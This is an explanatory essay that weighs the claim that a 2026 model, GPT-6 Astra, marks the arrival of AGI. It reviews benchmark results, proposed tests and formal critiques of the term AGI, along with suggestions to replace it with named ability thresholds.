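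If Brockman had said that Astra met the Charter definition, his claim would have been much easier to test. For that reason, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* finds it odd that the launch materials gave no GDPval score. Under that definition, Astra's low score on the Remote Labor Index would have been strong evidence against him, at least for freelance projects. The score doesn't count directly against his statement that "we're there", because he didn't explain what he meant by "there".

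Results from the launch also offer mixed support for dating the era from Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, against 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. But if computer use is what distinguishes the new era, a 2.4-point lead over Opus 5 is a weak reason to date it from Astra.

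The same launch post lists scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Astra scored 61.2, barely ahead of its predecessor Sol at 60.9, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Anyone who called Astra AGI based on that index would have to say the same of three Anthropic models that scored higher. Astra improved much more on other tests. It scored 0.84 out of 1 for transcribing the printed scores of string quartets, compared with 0.19 for Sol, and came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Whether September 2026 looks like a turning point therefore depends on the tests used, and Brockman didn't choose any tests to judge it by.

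### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, published its review on 10 September. The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

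Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, while the Robot Student Test requires it to earn a university degree. The review also covers video games, robots, self-driving cars, scientific discovery, METR's time horizons and DeepMind's levels. Astra's results on several recent benchmarks include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line. AGI Society found that nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

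A missing result is different from a failure. Astra has no body, so it can't take the Coffee Test unless someone connects it to a robot, and most current definitions of AGI don't require physical skills. But missing results don't support the claim that AGI has arrived either. Calling a system general is a claim about tasks it hasn't tried, and the case for that claim is weaker when more of the tests on the list haven't been taken.

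For the imitation game, the society's table lists only "Prior GPT evidence" instead of a result for Astra. Given how well GPT-4.5 had done on such a test, it is reasonable to guess that Astra would also do well. But developers sometimes change how a model talks, so a newer model may be worse at passing for a person even if it is better at mathematics.

The table has the same entry for the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by producing something that its designers can't explain from its design. This was hard when people wrote programs line by line. Developers of neural networks can rarely trace how a model arrived at a particular sentence, so a modern system might pass with ordinary work. Some of the older tests may no longer measure what their creators intended.

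### Abilities spread across several models

Five days after the launch, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society explains that this shouldn't be counted as evidence that Astra is AGI, because an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof. Astra turned the proof into a form that a computer could check and then verified it, which is also difficult work.

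If a company's best result in each field comes from a different model, no single system has all the abilities those results show. Suppose a company has one model that proves theorems, another that prepares tax returns and a third that controls a kitchen robot. Its press releases would cover mathematics, accounting and making coffee, but a customer who bought the theorem prover could not use it to prepare a tax return.

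One reasonable reply is that if the company put all three models behind one app that passed each request to the right model, the customer would have a general system in practice. The number of models inside would hardly matter. Tasks that need several abilities at once, such as planning a dinner within a budget and then cooking it, would show whether the combination worked. But this reply doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes, because Astra's users had no access to the internal model.

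How much this matters depends on whether a definition refers to "systems", as the Charter does, or to a single "system", as the 2019 contract with Microsoft did.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

When Huang said that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus pointed to a list of ten tasks. He and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had drawn it up for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Unlike Huang, they had said in advance what would count as evidence. AGI Society describes doing at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

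The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra has results relevant to the last two. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people typically need, and it formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. Neither result completes the task, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler than most commercial games and the proof task requires formalising "arbitrary" proofs, not just one.

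Three of the tasks require a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that did the other seven perfectly would still need one of these three to pass. Hardly anyone alive could pass, which supports Forrester's complaint that parts of the list look more like superintelligence. A system that passed would be good evidence that AGI had arrived, but one that scored seven could still be general by most definitions.

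Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a different test of invention, according to Bauschard. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it came up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The system couldn't have read the answer if the developers kept every later text out of its training. Like the Nobel task, though, the test requires something that one person in history is famous for doing.

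### The Australian specialists

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He said he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra couldn't. He added that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general.

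Walsh's prediction is easy to check, and people often find simple tasks that a new model gets wrong. But these failures are evidence only against a definition of AGI that allows no gaps. Marcus and Brundage would let a system fail two tasks out of ten, and the Charter's definition allows failure at nearly half of paid work. Brockman didn't claim that Astra matched every human ability, so he could be right by another definition even if Walsh's prediction holds.

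Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions themselves. She asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence, when what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. For example, looking after a toddler is economically valuable by the usual measures when a nursery pays someone to do it, but not when a parent uses the same skills at home. As for "generally smarter than humans", she asked which humans, at what, and with what tools.

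Johnson concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI on the public evidence, because no definition or measure was stable enough to support that judgement. Her reasoning shows only that OpenAI hadn't established that Astra was AGI, since judging that it wasn't would also require a stable definition. A more exact conclusion would be that nobody can say either way until they specify what they mean by AGI, and that the burden falls on whoever makes the announcement.

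### What the speakers stood to gain

Brockman and Huang both had a commercial interest in Astra being seen as AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the Financial Times presented Astra as arriving ahead of a planned stock market listing. It adds that cheaper Chinese models were already affecting arguments about OpenAI's value. Investors who think that OpenAI has built AGI will probably pay more for its shares. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that OpenAI uses. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them and that 400,000 more were coming.

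A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has an interest in making it, because the speaker might have made it whether or not it was true, though the interest doesn't make a claim or a criterion false.

As an invented example, suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AGI has arrived, and a chip seller would announce it 90% of the time if it had and 60% of the time if it hadn't. Hearing the announcement should raise your estimate only to about 27%. If an independent examiner would also say yes 90% of the time when AGI had arrived, but only 10% of the time when it hadn't, the examiner's yes should raise your estimate to about 69%. Both are equally good at recognising AGI when it exists, but the chip seller's announcement is weaker evidence because the seller is more likely to announce AGI when it hasn't arrived.

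Test results checked by an outsider need less of this discount. ARC Prize ran Astra on the games itself, so Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't affect the scores. Critics can have a stake too. Marcus, for example, loses his bet with Brundage if AI does eight of the ten tasks by the deadline.

OpenAI's plans to sell shares may also have encouraged caution, because investors can sue over a false statement of fact much more easily than over a vague opinion about an era. There is no evidence that this is why Brockman said "for me personally" or why the launch post avoided the subject.

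### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026 a US executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The same programs, with the same abilities, therefore counted as AI in law before and after the order.

In the order, "Super Intelligence" means all AI, from a program that only plays chess to systems well beyond any human. An agency can therefore have Super Intelligence in the official sense without having anything close to AGI.

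The order separates the name from ability even more completely than the Microsoft contract did, because a declaration of AGI would have changed the two companies' rights, while the order changed only the vocabulary. A historian who searches federal documents to find out when the US government began to think it had superintelligence will find a sudden increase in uses of the word in the autumn of 2026, and will need to know about the order to avoid drawing the wrong conclusion.

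## Arguments that no single criterion can settle the question

Rebecca Johnson would not call GPT-6 Astra AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That objection would apply to any system, however capable. Other critics have made broader versions of it, some blaming the vagueness of the word and others the choice of tasks or a conflict over values. Several conclude that people should give up the term.

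### Vagueness

Suppose a system that is clearly not AGI gains one minor ability every day, such as reading a bus timetable or noticing sarcasm, and after thirty years it clearly is AGI. It would be absurd to say that any one of those abilities made the difference, so any date chosen for AGI's arrival would be no better justified than the day before.

Children become adults gradually, but the law picks a birthday on which they count as adults. Eighteen is partly arbitrary, since 17 or 19 would also have worked, but 4 or 60 would be plainly wrong. AGI also develops gradually, so a date for it could likewise be arbitrary within a range and wrong outside it. How much the choice of date matters depends on the width of that range, from hardly at all for a few months to a lot for ten years.

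Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when the board had the power to declare AGI, argues in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* (2026) that the range of dates at which systems meet rival definitions of AGI has become wide. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimp to a human, systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Uneven progress spreads out the dates. Suppose AGI involves ten abilities and a system gains one every three months. It will meet a definition that requires six abilities a year before one that requires all ten. If the tenth ability takes eight years instead of three months, the gap grows to almost nine years.

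Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the best systems could only filter spam or read postcodes, the cloud was far away and the term pointed in a clear direction. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others. Toner notes that serious people said AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

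In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the term "AGI" by comparing progress towards it to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region has no clear boundary, but someone driving there from Los Angeles has to go north whether or not Santa Cruz counts as part of it.

Comparing AGI to the Bay Area is a good answer to anyone who thinks a word with unclear edges is meaningless. It is a weaker answer to Toner, who agrees that the word was useful when AGI was further away. A driver who has already reached Oakland needs a street address. The comparison also doesn't give a date of arrival, so people who make a payment depend on reaching AGI need to agree beforehand on what counts as reaching it.

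### Dependence on the choice of tasks

Suppose everyone agreed on how well a system must perform. They could still disagree about which tasks it must perform well on. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this into mathematics. In Majumdar's framework nobody can say simply that a system $A$ is AGI. The claim has to take the form

$$\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of tasks, $\mu$ gives the chance of drawing each task, $\Pi$ is the scoring rule and $B$ is a budget for computing power, time and other resources.

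The system must then satisfy nine axioms. The first is breadth:

$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \geq \theta\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

With a pass mark $\theta$ of 70% and a tolerated failure rate $\delta$ of 5%, a system has breadth if it scores at least 70% on at least 95% of the tasks drawn at random from the mix. The remaining axioms require it to learn a new task from limited practice, benefit from experience with other tasks, combine skills, cope with small changes, pursue broad goals, gain from tools, judge its own chances of success and obey constraints such as safety rules.

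Some of these axioms are odd. For example, the one about tools requires a system's average score to rise when it has access to tools, so a system that already got full marks without them would not count as AGI.

Majumdar proves that a system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof picks one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and makes each the only task in its mix. A chess program, for example, would do well on a mix of only chess and badly on a mix of only translation. But nobody would test for AGI with a mix of one task. The proof also sets the pass marks to suit the two scores, and it doesn't check that the system benefits from tools or earlier experience, which the axioms require.

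A result about changes to the mix is closer to real disputes. Suppose a system fails a share $f$ of the original tasks, and a tester replaces a share $\eta$ of the mix with a task that it can't do. It now fails

$$(1 - \eta)f + \eta$$

of the time. If the limit is 5% and the system was already failing 4%, replacing just over 1% of the mix is enough to take away its AGI status. If it had failed nothing, the tester would have to replace more than 5%. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but the proof covers only changes larger than the tolerated failure rate. The result is a warning about systems that barely pass. A companion theorem about robustness contains a plain error, because it treats any failure at all as exceeding the limit, which is right only when the limit is zero.

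For a finite list of tasks, trying to avoid this problem by requiring a system to succeed on every possible mix brings back the minimum rule. Majumdar shows that the system's guaranteed average is then its score on its worst task, because one possible mix contains only that task.

Majumdar's last main result is that no computer program can examine the code of any system and always determine correctly whether it is AGI. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a standard result that rules out a perfect checker for almost any question about what programs do. Software companies face the same limit but still test their products. The theorem may not apply here, since Majumdar's systems work within fixed time limits. If the list of tasks is finite, a checker could in principle run the system on all of them and add up the scores.

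Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI is undefined unless it states a mix of tasks, and that predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors". This is too strict for ordinary speech. Whether a car is reliable also depends on the roads, but a buyer and a seller usually have ordinary roads in mind. If the car copes with every kind of road a buyer might reasonably use, they don't have to specify which. In the same way, a system that passed on every reasonable mix of tasks would be AGI for practical purposes.

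In February 2026, the best scores were far higher on GDPval's office tasks than on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, though both are reasonable samples of paid work. So Majumdar's advice to name the tasks is sound, and forecasters can follow it, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it limited its question to mainly non-physical occupations.

### Contested concepts

Majumdar's argument leaves open the possibility that people might agree on a mix of tasks. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) gave a reason to doubt that they always will. When two people disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera, a chemist can settle the matter because they agree about what oil paint is. Chemistry can't settle whether the picture is a work of art if they have different ideas of what art should be.

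Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, explains Gallie's conditions for such a concept to readers in medical education, who have the same trouble with "competence" and "professionalism". The concept must carry value, be complex enough for reasonable people to weight its parts differently, and stay open to revision. The people arguing must know that they disagree, and each side must claim to be faithful to a shared original example. Vagueness alone does not meet these conditions, since people who disagree about exactly when a man becomes bald are not usually defending rival ideals of baldness.

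AGI fits most of this description. Calling a system intelligent is a kind of praise, and people weight memory, learning and paid work differently. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether there is a shared original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, since most definitions compare machines with people. But Gubrud and Goertzel's circle arrived at the phrase separately, for different purposes, so there is no single original use for later definitions to follow.

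Applying Gallie's label too freely can excuse people from defining their terms. Some disputes about words do end. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and textbooks changed, although many people still object. Such agreement needs a body that most users of the word accept, which AGI doesn't have. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* adds that disagreement can be useful, citing an argument that privacy is a contested concept and that disputes over it let the idea adapt as technology changes.

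Aguilera Briones expects the disagreement to outlast better evidence, and offers a way of comparing definitions without choosing a winner. The framework grades each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Testability:** whether competent people could agree on the result of a test.
- **Generality:** whether the definition requires breadth across areas fixed in advance, or success at unfamiliar tasks.
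- **Autonomy:** whether it makes clear if a system must act on its own.
- **Comparison:** whether it specifies the people or standard to compare the system with.
- **Stability:** whether the same rule keeps its meaning over time.

There is no total score. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who may revise it, who certifies that a system has met it, who gains from that verdict, and whether outsiders can check or appeal it.

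Aguilera Briones then tests the typical claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The table gives the grades and verdicts, which are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Kind of definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is AGI here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
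| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Only "Emerging" |
| Hendrycks's ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The claim passes only under the performance-based definition. Aguilera Briones attributes this to the phrase "well-educated adult", which covers two very different standards. A system might beat such an adult on many individual tasks, which is enough for a performance definition, but still lack the memory that the Hendrycks battery requires. The claim meets only the easier standard but gains credibility from its association with the harder one.

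This diagnosis is useful, but the grades should be treated with caution. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and says nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same grades. The performance-based definition is a particular concern because no researcher or company proposed it in that form. Aguilera Briones assembled it from common phrases, so its low grades for comparison and stability partly reflect details the reconstruction leaves out. A real performance-based definition might specify its tasks and reference group, and score much better.

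Some of the verdicts are also out of date. The "no" under Chollet's definition relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. That score came from competition programs, not the general systems the claim is about. Astra has since scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, so the verdict would now need a different argument.

The audit may be more useful than the grades because it relies on facts that two people can check. Aguilera Briones applies it to the ability levels at which companies promise extra safeguards. OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its framework. Anthropic also certifies its own models, but it keeps a public log of changes to its policy and says it wants outside review. Neither company gives the affected public a say. Governments that write AGI into their own rules can come to depend on thresholds of this kind. Aguilera Briones is most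 concerned about Latin America, where 19 countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its AI investment, and so have little influence over definitions made elsewhere. Aguilera Briones proposes that such countries build the expertise to challenge a definition, which costs much less than building a rival model.

### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Sceptics are said to name an ability that machines lack and then lose interest in it once a machine acquires it, while companies are said to promise something extraordinary and then give its name to whatever they manage to build.

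People who accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts often treat many sceptics as one person. If one critic said in 1990 that chess required real intelligence and another says today that lasting memory does, neither has changed position. A person moves the goalposts by accepting a test and then rejecting it because a machine passed. Chollet can't fairly be accused of this over games such as Dota 2, since he argued in 2019 that skill at a single game would never be enough.

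The better complaint is that some standards are so strict that practical ability stops mattering. Aguilera Briones describes the opposing argument that a system able to do most of what an educated adult is paid to do should not also need the adult's kind of memory or the ability to solve contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones grants that this "has force" but treats it as an argument for one definition over another, and says its supporters should make it openly and disclose any interest they have in the result.

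Companies have strong reasons to lower their standard for AGI. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AI companies have loudly promised AGI within a few years, so never declaring it could be expensive. But it is hard to prove that a company has lowered its standard if it never set one. OpenAI has described AGI in several ways, and its co-founder Greg Brockman didn't commit to any of them in 2026.

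Todd thinks a low bar also does harm by making AGI seem unimportant. If people are told that AGI is already here and life goes on much as before, they may ignore warnings about systems that really could do almost everything a person can.

Revising a test is sometimes honest. Suppose a school finds that pupils have been passing its French exam by memorising ten dialogues. It can fairly write new dialogues, because the exam was meant to measure French and the old version had stopped doing so. It can't fairly announce that being good at French now requires Italian, or find fault with the dialogues only after seeing that a pupil it dislikes has passed.

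A revision to a test is legitimate if it repairs a fault that would have mattered whichever system had passed, and if the examiners announce it before they test the next systems. They should also keep the old results on record, with the version of the test that produced them. The change from the first ARC test to ARC-AGI-2 mostly meets these conditions. Aguilera Briones praises it as public, justified and applied only to later results, but gives the ARC programme a partial grade for stability because scores on the two versions can't be directly compared. This loss is hard to avoid, because developers have longer to train on a test that never changes.

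### Proposals to drop AGI as a milestone or a goal

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that it doesn't matter when AGI arrives. They think its arrival will be less obvious than the atomic bomb's and its effects slower. The first nuclear test left no doubt that the bomb worked, and the bomb soon affected the war and world politics. With AGI, they argue, no level of ability has special significance, and even a very capable system changes the economy only as firms redesign their work, train staff and develop products around it. Electricity and computers took decades to spread in this way.

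They also separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do. A model might know enough to run a clinical trial, but it can't experiment on patients unless a hospital lets it. On this view, nobody can tell from a new model alone whether it will transform anything, so people can identify AGI only in hindsight. They write that a company's declaration is "not an actionable event" and has no implications for businesses or policymakers.

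In "AGI is not a milestone", published in May 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a company's announcement of AGI has no implications for how businesses should plan. That was false of at least one business at the time, because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology still depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that lawyers, not the technology, had created that consequence.

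Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is the more important one, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI agents spread quickly at Anthropic, but an AI company is a very unusual employer, so its speed is weak evidence about hospitals or builders. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they could be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself, and they want early warning systems for it. But they argue that AGI is a poor name for that danger, because a system might be AGI without being able to improve itself, or the reverse.

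Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a similar point about safety. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he thinks AGI may be the wrong breakthrough to wait for because AI's abilities are jagged. A system could be weak in some areas and already dangerous in others, so he wants scientists to evaluate the dangerous abilities directly. Bengio also co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, which is consistent with this view because a person can help to measure AGI without thinking that safety work should wait for it.

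Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues object to AGI as a research goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps:

- The shared word creates an illusion of agreement.
- Vague goals encourage bad science, because no result can count against them.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money or luck decides which goals the field adopts.
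- Developers rely on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for.
- The people whom the technology affects, and experts from other fields, have little say.

The paper's most distinctive point is about putting off decisions on what a system is for. An engineer can test a lift because the builder has specified the load and the number of floors. If a company sells a system for every purpose, nobody has specified its normal conditions, so it is hard to say what would count as a fault. The paper recommends specific and varied goals, chosen by a wider group of people.

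The paper also considers the reply that researchers should improve the definition of AGI instead, and accepts that DeepMind's levels avoid some of the traps. It still argues for dropping AGI as a goal. The goal's appeal is that it gives the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and the word now carries too much hype for a careful definition to overcome. The point about hype may be right, but chasing benchmark scores and ignoring affected communities are problems across AI research, and the paper doesn't show that groups aiming at AGI do worse than others. If the field must have an overall goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings, which is no easier to test than AGI.

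### A replacement: superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want to replace the goal of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence. The group, which includes Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, argues that people aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program, and we call him good only because the rest of us are worse. They argue that evolution made us good at what helped us survive, and that we don't notice the countless tasks we can't do.

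One proposed alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), is a system that can learn to beat people at anything they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't do. Developers would measure it by how quickly it learns. This is close to Chollet's idea, but it doesn't use human learning as a benchmark.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each. Both sides may be right, because they mean different things by "general", but the reply doesn't undermine the usual definitions of AGI. Those definitions require the range of a person, which is wide compared with a chess program's, not success at every computable task.

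SAI also inherits most of the problems it was meant to solve. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the Charter definition because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks, but SAI has to be able to learn "any task humans can do", which is a longer list. Measuring the speed of learning doesn't help until someone chooses what the system should learn. They leave "utility", which decides which non-human tasks count, for others to define. (Their table of failed definitions even includes the Charter's wording twice, credited to different sources and with a different fault each time.)

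Their preference for specialists also fits poorly with progress in 2026. They write that the AI that folds our proteins should not fold our laundry, and it is plausible that a specialist will usually be better or cheaper at a single job. But Astra writes software, checks proofs and learns unfamiliar games, so developers have not had to give up breadth to get strong performance.

### Separate thresholds for named abilities

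Toner and Todd suggest a more modest change, which is to name the particular ability that matters. Someone who says that everything will be different "after AGI" usually has a mechanism in mind, and can state it:

| Ability | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research | AI might then improve much faster |
| Doing most remote work at a skilled person's cost or less | The revenue could pay for further AI research |
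| Adapting to new work as well as people do | People might lose jobs without finding others |
| Making its own chips, power and software | AI might no longer need people |
| Being conscious | People might owe it moral consideration |

The capabilities grouped under the term AGI could arrive years apart, and a system might never have some of them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, already uses a sequence of separate milestones, which begins with an "Automated Coder" that could replace all the software engineers on a company's AGI project and ends with superintelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* adds that people who use specific terms are easier to prove wrong.

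The case for keeping the rough term "AGI" is mostly practical. Todd admits that the precise terms are much less catchy and that nearly all online searches are for "AI" or "AGI". A minister with two minutes to explain why AI might matter more than the last new technology can't go through five thresholds. But the term may be less widely understood than its users think. Todd reports that only about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference and about 10% of the public seemed to know what "AGI" stood for.

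The term "AGI" is good enough for saying roughly where AI is heading, but a named ability is better for a contract, a law or a bet. Named abilities also have unclear edges, though usually narrower ones. Todd suggests counting AI research as automated when giving up the AI would slow a company's progress more than dismissing all its human researchers. This test is much clearer than asking whether the AI is generally intelligent, but a company is unlikely to try both, so someone would still have to estimate the answer.
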